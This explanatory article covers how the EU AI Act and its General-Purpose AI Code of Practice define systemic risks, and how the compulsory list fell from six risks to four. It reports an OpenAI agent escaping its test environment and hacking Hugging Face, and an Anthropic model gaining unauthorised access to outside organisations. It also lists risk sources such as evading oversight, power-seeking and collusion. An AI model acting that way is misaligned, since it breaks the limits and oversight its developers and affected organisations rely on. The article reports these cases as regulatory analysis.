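# How regulators classify systemic risks from general-purpose AI, and how the lists are kept current

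## What "systemic risk" means in EU law and what the list is for

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most of the Act covers finished products that contain AI, but one chapter covers the large models that companies build these products on. That chapter places extra duties on the makers of the most capable models, who must look for "systemic risks" in their models and reduce the ones they find.

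The legislators left the list of these risks to a code of practice rather than putting it in the Act's articles. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks, down from six in an earlier draft, that every company using the code must always assess. They are cyber offence (help with attacks on computer systems); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people.

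### The definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3* page, part of its official online edition of the Act, defines the basic terms. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many different products. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. The definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This exclusion matters for the first enforcement cases.

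A provider is any person, company or public body that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This definition applies even if the provider gives the model away. It also applies whatever country the provider is based in, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Act.

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and "the severity of that harm", but gives no formula for combining them. A common reading is that the two should be multiplied, so that a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths weighs the same as ten certain deaths. Article 3(2) does not require providers or regulators to treat those two cases alike, and the choice of formula matters a good deal for a list made up largely of rare and very bad events.

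Systemic risk, in Article 3(65), is a narrower thing, and it is worth going through the definition clause by clause.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative and rises whenever someone releases a better model. Suppose that only the best models can give useful help with dangerous laboratory work, and that two years later small, cheap models can too. The danger has grown, but if the definition is read literally, it is harder to call the danger specific to the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly addresses this problem by stating that models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for instance through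 their reach or through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These effects may be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so a risk can qualify before any harm occurs.

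Last, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use those products. If a model readily gives out instructions for an attack, every product built on it may do the same.

Under the AI Act, a risk can be systemic without spreading from one victim to another, because one widely used model can do damage in many places at once. In finance, systemic risk usually means that one institution fails, its creditors take losses, confidence falls and the failure spreads until the whole system stops working. The Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, also uses the term. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, reads the EU court's 2025 judgment on that law in *Amazon v. European Commission* as treating systemic risks as large-scale societal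 risks and rejecting the analogy with finance. The judgment is a strong hint about how to read the AI Act, but not a ruling on it.

The two meanings of "systemic risk" sometimes overlap. On 25 June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, issued a formal warning about systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models.

### Which models fall under the duty

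*Article 51* on the European Commission's site classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A developer can estimate the number of operations before anyone has tested the model. That number is only a proxy for capabilities, and a provider can contest the presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must show from the model's actual capabilities that it presents no systemic risk despite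 its size.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel consists of independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The criteria include the results of capability tests, the number of users, how easily the model scales and what tools it can use. A model of moderate ability with a very large number of users could therefore come under the duty. This is slightly at odds with Article 3(65), which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

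The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. This list is separate from the code's list of four risks, and adding a model to it does not require changing those risks.

### The duty to assess, and the instruction to name the risks

Article 55 sets out what providers of these models must do. In the 2024 text of the Act from the Council of the EU, there are four duties:

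- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

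None of this tells a provider which risks to assess. Article 56(2) hands that question to the codes of practice, which should cover "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level" and, where appropriate, their sources. The European Commission's *Recital 116* has a plainer name for the result, a "risk taxonomy". (A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law. It guides interpretation but creates no duties by itself.)

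The drafters of the code did have some raw material. The European Commission's *Recital 110* offers examples of systemic risk, with the warning that they "include, but are not limited to" the ones it names. It opens with broad effects such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. Then it turns to the concerns that "international approaches have so far identified":

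- intentional misuse, and unintended problems of control when a model departs from human intent;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to making weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- the effects of tool use, such as control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
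- disinformation and harm to privacy;
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to a whole city or field of activity.

The last item is close to the financial sense of "systemic". The list mixes harms (discrimination), abilities (finding software vulnerabilities) and ways in which harm spreads (the chain reaction). Anyone turning it into working rules had to separate these and decide which ones to make compulsory.

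### The code and its signatories

*European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC), reports that thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. The code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

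Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and the big Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list either. The number of signatories is a poor measure of the code's reach, since many of the 21 are small firms that the safety chapter may never apply to. The code's reach depends on which frontier developers have signed, and most of the American ones have.

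By signing the code, a provider states that it intends to follow it. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, which gives them more predictable oversight and less paperwork, but it has not promised to treat them as compliant. Under Article 55, only a harmonised standard, a technical norm that the EU's standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, brings a "presumption of conformity". Until such a standard exists, providers "may rely on" a code. According to the code's own statement of objectives, which Zacherl reproduces in an unofficial web edition, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

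Refusing to sign the code does not prove a breach, but a provider that has not signed still has every duty in Article 55 and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". In practice, the AI Office may well judge such providers against the code anyway. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed or to be complying with the code's three chapters in some other way.

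### What the Commission can enforce, and what it has done

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict the model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*), so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's rules, intentionally or through negligence, and refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission must consider the commitments a provider has made under a code when it sets the amount. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August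 2027 to comply.

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026 and adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says the 30-odd companies, including Chinese ones, were asked about safety and security instead, so it is not quite clear which companies had to answer which questions. Arab48 also notes that a request for information is not a finding of breach. The Commission appears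 to have gone no further than these requests by early December 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent (a model set up to act on its own) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

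Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these cases. Article 3(63) excludes models in research or development that have not yet reached the market, while Article 55 covers risks that stem from "the development" of a model. One way to reconcile the two is to hold a provider responsible for the development stage of any model it later puts on the market, but not for a model it never releases. If that reading is right, the Act does not cover unreleased models, where loss of control might well appear first.

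### What a place on the list changes

Recital 110 mentions both help with cyberattacks and large-scale discrimination. Of these two harms, only cyber offence is among the code's four specified risks.

A signatory with a new frontier model must assess the risk of cyber offence. It must test what the model can do, estimate the risk, and define levels of risk, which the code calls "systemic risk tiers". It then compares the model with these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory must add safeguards or hold the model back. The signatory reports all of this to the AI Office, whose staff can check the tests and dispute the conclusions.

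With discrimination, the signatory must first decide whether its model poses a systemic risk of that kind. To do so, it works through an appendix of broader risk types, which BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as a non-exhaustive list for developers to consider. If the signatory finds such a risk, much the same process follows, with tests, tiers and a place in the report. Otherwise, it has nothing further to test. The legal duty still applies, since Article 55 covers all systemic risks and not just four, but the AI Office would have to conclude that the provider had judged wrongly and then use its powers to enforce the duty. The provider usually knows its model better than regulators do, but it also pays for every extra evaluation and bears the cost of any delay, which is a reason not to leave the gravest risks to its discretion.

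The list matters much less once harm has happened, because a signatory must report a serious incident whether or not the risk behind it was one of the four listed. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. BCLP gives the reporting deadlines as two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

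## How the EU list was chosen: six named risks in the first draft, four in the final code

The independent experts who wrote the code began in October 2024 and published a first version by 14 November. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, drew on nearly 430 consultation submissions, but the experts admitted it was "light in detail". All of its material on which risks count as systemic is in Measure 6, which follows the wording of Article 56(2), with separate parts for the types, nature and sources of risk.

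### Six types, and a question about criteria

Signatories had to treat six things as systemic risks:

- **Cyber offence:** offensive capabilities such as finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** scientific help with designing, developing, acquiring or using such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** the inability to control powerful autonomous models.
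- **Automated AI research and development:** using models to do AI research, which could greatly speed up the field and make the next models unpredictable.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** large-scale manipulation and disinformation, with election interference and loss of trust in the media among the examples.
- **Large-scale discrimination:** illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies.

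The six named risks differ in kind. Discrimination is a harm, while automated AI research is an activity that hurts nobody by itself. The draft said signatories "may" add further risks, so they could comply without adding any. The drafters suggested several, including major accidents, mass surveillance and damage to economic stability.

The drafters listed eight dimensions for describing the nature of a risk: where it originates, who drives it, whether anyone intends it, whether it has a precedent, how its probability compares with its severity, how fast it develops, how visible it is, and whether events follow a linear course or set off feedback loops and chain reactions. If a lone attacker uses a model to help make a new pathogen, the attacker acts deliberately and in secret, and the harm is improbable but enormous. If a model that screens job applications marks down people from one ethnic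 group, nobody intends the harm, it builds up gradually, and it has happened before. The eight dimensions describe both cases equally well but don't rank one above the other.

The sources came in three groups. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as planning over long periods or copying itself. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceiving people or showing bias. The third group covers a model's "affordances", meaning the tools and access people give it, and its surroundings, such as how many people use it and whether someone could steal it. Some subjects appear in the measure as both a type of risk and a source. Offensive hacking is listed as a type of risk and again as a capability. Discrimination is listed as a type of risk, and bias appears among the propensities.

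The drafters then asked stakeholders what makes a risk systemic, which risks to add to the list first, and how the code should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. (Legislators have since partly answered the last question with a ban in the amended Act.) Asking for the criteria after publishing the list was a little odd, and it invited the objection that nobody had explained why these six risks were on it. The drafters also assumed that the list would grow, since they asked which risks to add first.

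### From six to five to four

The first draft attracted 354 submissions. The drafters published their criteria in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which was open for comment until 15 January 2025. Some criteria came from Article 3(65), starting with whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Others concerned the nature of the risk: whether the harm happens quickly, cascades or is hard to reverse, and whether a few people could do great damage. The remaining, practical criteria were whether the major international reports recognise the risk, whether a provider can assess it, and whether anyone has already shown how to assess at least part of it.

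In the first draft, "nature" was a way of describing any risk. This change made it a way of choosing between risks, with sudden and irreversible ones at an advantage. The pathogen case meets nearly all of these criteria, more than the hiring case does.

Discrimination nevertheless stayed on the list, which now had five entries. The drafters explained it more fully, giving the example of a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to many products built on it. They also excluded deliberate misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. The AI Office noted that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never sign the code. It suggested that the list might therefore belong in the Office's own guidelines, but the list stayed in the code.

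The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from the compulsory list. The Commission unveiled the draft on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In their summary of changes, the drafters explained that they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that some risks they had considered earlier, though serious, were "better addressed" by the AI Act's chapters on finished AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online platforms. They did not mention discrimination by name, but it was the only one of the five risks removed.

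The drafters also deleted the practical criteria, saying that these might change and could depend on each signatory's circumstances. Discrimination had met those criteria fairly well, because international reports recognise it and researchers had already published many tests of bias in language models. It fits the remaining criteria less well, such as speed and a close tie to the most advanced capabilities. The drafters did not connect the two changes, but deleting the practical criteria weakened the case for keeping discrimination on the list.

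The final code of July 2025 kept the four risks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built an example company policy around them, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025). A company following the policy assesses the "four primary risk categories" for every model, then looks for any other systemic risk specific to that model's capabilities.

| Category | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
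|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory; now about large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| CBRN risks | Compulsory; weapons attacks | Compulsory; mentions lower barriers for attackers | Compulsory; also covers accidents | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory, under the old name | Compulsory |
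| Automated AI research | Compulsory, under its own heading | An example within loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | No heading of its own |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Compulsory; includes disinformation | Compulsory, as "large-scale, harmful manipulation" | Compulsory, as "harmful manipulation"; centred on distorting people's decisions | Compulsory, as harmful manipulation |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Moved to "other types of risks" | Not among the four |

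So the drafters dropped only one of the six risks. The second draft moved automated AI research under the heading on loss of control and stated that capabilities are not risks in themselves. That is a fair point, and critics of the first draft had made it too. But the move narrowed the entry. The first draft covered models doing AI research that could greatly increase the pace of development, whoever was in charge. By the third draft, the entry covered autonomous research that leads to new high-risk models emerging unpredictably "without adequate risk mitigations". A developer whose models triple the speed of its research, with staff checking every step, falls within the first draft's wording but is much harder to fit under a heading about losing control.

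The third draft also narrowed the manipulation entry. Threats to democratic processes and the spread of false content, which made up much of what the first draft had called disinformation, joined discrimination on the list of other types. The third draft kept "discriminatory bias" as a source of risk, so signatories had to consider it as a possible cause of the risks they were assessing, even though discrimination was no longer one of the risks they always had to assess.

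### Why research catalogues are longer

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) lists 13 categories of systemic risk, compared with the four risks named in the final EU code. The categories include environmental harm, structural discrimination, governance failures and loss of control. The paper also lists 50 sources that contribute to these risks, notably gaps in knowledge, the difficulty of recognising harm and the unpredictable course of AI development. Both lists are drawn from 86 papers, selected from 1,781 documents.

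A catalogue from the AI Standards Lab, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), collects both the things that give rise to risk and the measures against them, for people who write technical standards. Its compilers warn that their categories overlap and are only an aid to searching, and they leave readers to choose their own taxonomy. They name the AI Risk Repository as the work most like theirs. The repository, which researchers at MIT maintain, merges existing classifications of AI risk into seven domains:

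- discrimination and toxicity;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- malicious actors and misuse;
- human-computer interaction;
- socioeconomic and environmental harm;
- the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

The code's four risks fall mostly within two of these, misuse and system safety, though manipulation could arguably also go under misinformation or human-computer interaction. The repository also sorts risks by whether a human or an AI causes them and whether the cause is intentional, much as the first draft did under "nature".

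The lists of 13 and four are not quite comparable, because part of the difference in length comes from how finely each list divides its subject. The third draft's entry on loss of control covers deception, self-replication, resistance to changed goals and autonomous AI research, which someone else might well count as four risks.

Most of the difference comes from the criteria for including a risk. Uuk and colleagues start from the AI Act's definition, but they take it to mean large-scale threats that can affect entire societies or economies. They keep the scale but drop the requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Their catalogue includes environmental harm because papers describe it and the damage may be large. It is hard to fit under Article 3(65), because the electricity a model uses depends on its size and number of users, not on its capabilities. Governance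 failures are harder still to fit, because they are failings of institutions and a provider cannot test a model for them. Help with making a biological weapon fits much more easily if only the strongest models can give it.

The number of papers on a risk also doesn't measure how likely or severe it is. Uuk and colleagues call their taxonomy a snapshot of the academic literature, and academics may write about a risk because it is easy to study or because funders care about it. They may also have written little about a serious risk because it is new.

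Including a minor risk also does more harm in a compulsory list than in a catalogue. A catalogue's reader loses a minute on it, but a compulsory list makes every signatory carry out a full assessment of it for each new frontier model. Minor risks therefore belong in a catalogue but not in a compulsory list. The catalogues are best used to check for omissions, and the obvious omission from the EU list is discrimination, which appears in both Uuk and colleagues' catalogue and the repository.

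### The charge that speculation came first

Before discrimination was removed from the list, CDT Europe (2024), the Brussels arm of the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that the first draft put severe but poorly evidenced dangers ahead of harms that were already happening. It argued that there was little sign of current or imminent models adding much to the cyber and CBRN risks posed by existing technology, and that "loss of control" was vague. Bias came last in the list, in a narrow form, despite a good deal of research documenting it.

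CDT Europe asked for several changes:

- a broader discrimination entry, without the qualifiers "large-scale" and "illegal", covering bias in any highly consequential decision;
- new entries for child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance;
- a new order, from the least speculative risk to the most, or a statement that the order meant nothing.

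It objected to "large-scale" because a small minority might never be numerous enough to qualify, even though the right exists mainly to protect minorities. It also raised concerns about free expression. Every election campaign is an attempt to persuade, and research towards a vaccine is not always easy to tell apart from research towards a weapon.

The model-sharing platform Hugging Face also criticized the list in its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024). It argued that the main danger from general-purpose models would be unintended, arising when immature products are deployed in places where failure spreads. As an example, it said a fault in AI-generated code might cause a worldwide outage like the one that followed the failure at the security company CrowdStrike. It proposed regrouping the risks under inappropriate deployment in critical settings, information security at scale,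 and abuse at scale. It also suspected that the drafters had picked the six risks partly because large developers already had policies on those subjects and would readily agree to them.

The practical criteria in the second draft give that suspicion some support. One of them was whether providers or researchers had already shown how to assess a risk, which favors risks that companies already test for. But this criterion does not explain why discrimination was left off the final list, since many tests for it existed.

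Both organisations called the list speculative, but CDT Europe wanted more compulsory entries, while Hugging Face, by the time of the third draft, wanted fewer. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted cyber offence as concrete and measurable and suggested moving the other three risks to the non-compulsory list, at least until a review two years later. It did not ask for discrimination to return. Its main argument was that, without scientific consensus on how to measure a risk, a large company can still produce test results loosely related to it, while a small open developer that depends on shared methods cannot show that it has been careful. The problem is real, although Hugging Face has an interest in raising it because its business depends on such developers.

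The claims about evidence in these submissions date from 2024 and early 2025, and some have held up better than others. Hugging Face called loss of control closer to "a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. It is debatable whether a break-in during an evaluation is loss of control in the code's sense, but the scenario can no longer be called science fiction. The evidence on bias also still stands, so better evidence for the listed risks is not a reason to leave discrimination off the list.

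The drafters had an answer in principle to the charge of speculation. Article 3(65) covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, and the drafters' recitals invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific data does not justify waiting. This seems to me the right policy for irreversible harms, because a list limited to documented catastrophes would come too late to prevent the first one.

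 It does not settle whether discrimination belongs on the list as well.

That question became the main dispute with the third draft. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the four drafting groups, told the AI Office that the text was moving away from "the spirit of the EU AI Act". In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups added that the code would make a poor model for later standards because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information. The drafters themselves described the code as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard.

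For the second tier of risks, the third draft said that signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, provided it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Some critics therefore overstated the change. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes this tier as having gone from "additional" to "optional", but in the passage it quotes, the drafters used "optional" for risk tiers, not for the risks themselves. The duty was still conditional, and the provider decided whether the condition applied. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) also criticizes the draft because outside assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had identified, so they had no obligation to notice if it wrongly left out discrimination.

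### What Article 3(65) requires

The legal argument depends on the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Discrimination easily meets the rest of the definition in Article 3(65). Fundamental rights are among the interests the article names, and a biased model can pass its bias on to every product built on it, so the risk can spread across the value chain.

In the drafters' reading, a systemic risk must come from capabilities that only the most advanced models have. Biased models existed long before today's frontier models, and a small, cheap model can also discriminate, for example when it is used in hiring. On this view, discrimination is a serious problem with AI in general rather than one for the few frontier providers in particular.

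CDT reads the definition more broadly. It argues that the Act's classification test already singles out the most capable models, so also requiring each risk to stem from their special capabilities defeats the purpose. In its view, the scale of a model's impact is what matters. It cites the recitals, and *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* does state that systemic risks increase with both a model's capabilities and its reach. CDT also notes that serious incidents include breaches of obligations protecting fundamental rights, and that the Commission may write its own specifications where standards neglect those rights.

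CDT's reading makes the word "specific" redundant. If every large-scale risk from a qualifying model were systemic, the legislators would have needed only the classification test. Article 3(65) does mention reach as one way for a risk to have a significant impact on the market, but the risk must still be linked to the model's capabilities. A recital cannot remove that condition from the article.

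The drafters' reading also has a problem if applied strictly, because older and weaker models can help with some hacking, and people manipulated each other at scale long before AI. These risks become specific to frontier models only when the drafters describe them at a level that weaker models cannot reach, as the third draft does with "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". Discrimination could be described in the same way. Hugging Face's comments on the first draft give the example of a model that can summarise a person's whole history and legal situation well enough for an authority to use it in assigning unemployment benefits. Any discrimination that resulted would depend on high capability, because no authority would hand such decisions to a weak model.

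CDT also cites some direct evidence, from research on dialect prejudice published in March 2024. In that research, larger language models became better at understanding African-American English but could also become more prejudiced against its speakers. If so, that risk grows as models improve. This is only one line of research on one dialect, and a larger model is not necessarily among the most advanced, so it cannot prove the whole argument. It is enough to undermine any claim that discrimination never arises from advanced capabilities.

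Recital 110 rules out that claim, since it gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of systemic risk. The third draft did not make the claim, because it kept discrimination among the other types of risk that a signatory might have to select. The drafters' list is therefore compatible with the Act, but the Act did not require it. In the second draft, they had named specificity to high-impact capabilities as their first criterion, and discrimination was one of the five risks they chose. The third draft quotes the same definition but leaves discrimination off the list. The law had not changed between the two drafts, so the omission reflects a different judgment about how to apply it.

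### Whether other laws fill the gap

The drafters' other reason was that different laws deal with these risks better, but Article 3(65) makes no exception for risks that other laws cover. Cyber offence is on the list even though every EU country already has laws against hacking. The reason is still worth considering as policy, because whether a model discriminates often depends on where people use it. The same model may be harmless in a translation service and harmful when a bank uses it to decide on loans, and the bank can examine its own decisions while the model's provider cannot. Even Hugging Face, which found the discrimination entry better grounded than most, doubted that one could measure the risk well outside a particular use. The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is meant for providers of models and does not regulate AI systems, the finished products.

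CDT's reply is that each of the four laws leaves part of the problem uncovered:

- **The AI Act's rules on AI systems** apply to a product only if it falls into one of the Act's risk categories, and many products built on a frontier model will not. Full assessments of the impact on fundamental rights are a duty for public authorities and some private bodies only. The maker of a high-risk product must manage risks that it can reduce through the product's own design or by giving adequate technical information, and bias inside someone else's model may be beyond its reach.
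- **The GDPR** protects personal data. How it applies to AI models is still under discussion, and the EU's data protection authorities have said that whether a model is anonymous, and so outside that law, needs a case-by-case assessment.
- **The Digital Services Act** requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that develops a model but runs no such service escapes them.
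- **The Digital Markets Act** binds only companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and it contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

This is the strongest part of CDT's case, and it holds whichever reading of Article 3(65) is correct. But it is limited, because the list covers only the laws that the drafters named and leaves out ordinary anti-discrimination law. CDT Europe had pointed out in its earlier submission that it was unclear how that law applied to AI, and that equality bodies had long recognised the limits of the characteristics it protects. Even so, an employer that rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin is breaking the law whether or not software made the choice.

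But such a law is enforced after the discrimination has happened, and against the employer, who may be unable to find or fix the cause. Under the third draft, a provider had to document how it looked for bias in its training data, but did not have to share those details with the companies building products with its model. A recruitment firm could then be answerable for a bias that it did not create and could not see, while the only company able to test for it at the source had no fixed obligation to do so. One remedy would be to return discrimination to the list of risks that every provider must assess. A narrower one would leave the list at four and require providers to give their bias test results to the companies using their models, since the drafters wanted those companies to be responsible.

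## How the code sorts risks by type, nature and source

For risks outside the compulsory four, such as discrimination and harm to mental health, a provider first decides whether its model poses a systemic risk of that kind. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the material for this decision in Appendix 1 of the final safety chapter and the procedure in Measures 2.1 and 2.2. It describes a risk by its type (what it harms), its nature (how it behaves) and its source (what causes it).

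### Five types of harm

The drafters took the five types straight from Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then gave a long run of examples without saying which type each one belongs to:

- major accidents, and damage to infrastructure or other critical sectors;
- harm to the mental health of the public;
- discrimination, and threats to privacy, personal data, free expression and access to information;
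- harm to the environment and to non-human welfare;
- threats to democratic processes and economic security, and the concentration of power;
- illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent.

Privacy clearly falls under fundamental rights, and major accidents fall under safety. Non-human welfare, which presumably means animal welfare, fits only under the catch-all type, "society as a whole", and not very well.

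Signatories must draw on these examples when they look for risks, so a provider cannot excuse leaving out mental health by saying it was overlooked. But the provider may drop an example after an initial review, which takes much less work than assessing it.

The types overlap, as the drafters acknowledged. An attack on a hospital's computers, for example, threatens health, safety and public security. The overlap does little harm, because a signatory's duties are the same under all five types. Signatories use the types to search for risks, so it is better for a risk to fall under two types than under none.

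### Three essential characteristics and six contributing ones

The three essential characteristics repeat the conditions in Article 3(65):

- **The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.** Only the best models might be able to guide a novice through difficult laboratory work, for example.
- **It has a significant impact on the Union market.** A flaw in AI-written software might stop card payments in several countries.
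- **The impact can spread at scale across the value chain.** A trick that gets around a model's safeguards may work in every product built on it.

The word "market" is awkward for harms that aren't mainly economic. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider two readings. The narrow one counts only economic effects, which would suit a law based on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. They prefer a broad reading, in which law and fundamental rights are part of the Union market, so serious damage to rights is also an impact on the market. They admit that the wording does not settle the matter and would like legislators to delete the phrase. The choice may matter less than it seems, since most large harms also cost money, as when biased hiring software, one of their examples, puts people in the wrong jobs.

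The six contributing characteristics make a risk more likely to count as systemic:

- **Dependence on capability:** the risk grows as models improve, or appears only at the frontier. A model that finds software flaws becomes more dangerous as it finds subtler ones.
- **Dependence on reach:** the risk grows with the number of users. Slightly wrong medical advice hurts few people in a small app and many in a service with 100 million users.
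- **Speed:** the harm may outpace the response. An automated attack can hit thousands of servers before their owners install a fix.
- **Cascading:** one harm sets off others. A power cut stops water pumps, and then hospitals run short of water.
- **Irreversibility:** the damage is permanent or very hard to repair. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread.
- **Asymmetric impact:** a few people or events cause disproportionate harm. One person with a stolen password might shut down a port.

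The code does not weight these six characteristics or set a minimum number. A risk can be systemic without any of them, and even a risk with all six is not systemic if it fails one of the essential conditions. Dependence on capability does very little to distinguish risks, because a risk specific to high-impact capabilities will nearly always have it. The last four characteristics describe sudden disasters much better than slow harms spread over many people, so a provider that simply counts characteristics will tend to rank slow harms low.

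### Thirty-seven sources

The drafters listed 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances that can give rise to systemic risk. The list is open-ended. By what they do, the sources fall into eleven groups:

| Kind of source | Group | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Direct help with harm | Offensive hacking; CBRN and similar weapons; serious infringement of fundamental rights; manipulation, persuasion and deception |
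| Capabilities | Working without people | Acting autonomously; learning new tasks; long-term planning and forecasting |
| Capabilities | Escaping or outgrowing control | Reasoning about itself, including recognising a test; evading oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research |
| Capabilities | Acting on the world | Handling text, images, audio and video; using tools and computers; controlling physical systems |
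| Propensities | Conflict with people's aims or rules | Departing from human intent; disregarding human values; using abilities harmfully; acting without regard to the law; seeking power or resisting changes to its goals |
| Propensities | Poor output | Making things up; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance |
| Propensities | Dealings with other AI | Collusion; failed coordination or conflict |
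| Affordances and context | What the model can reach | Tools, computing power and physical systems; the capacity to run fast and in parallel; interactions with other AI |
| Affordances and context | Release and supervision | Release strategy; level of human oversight; lack of transparency |
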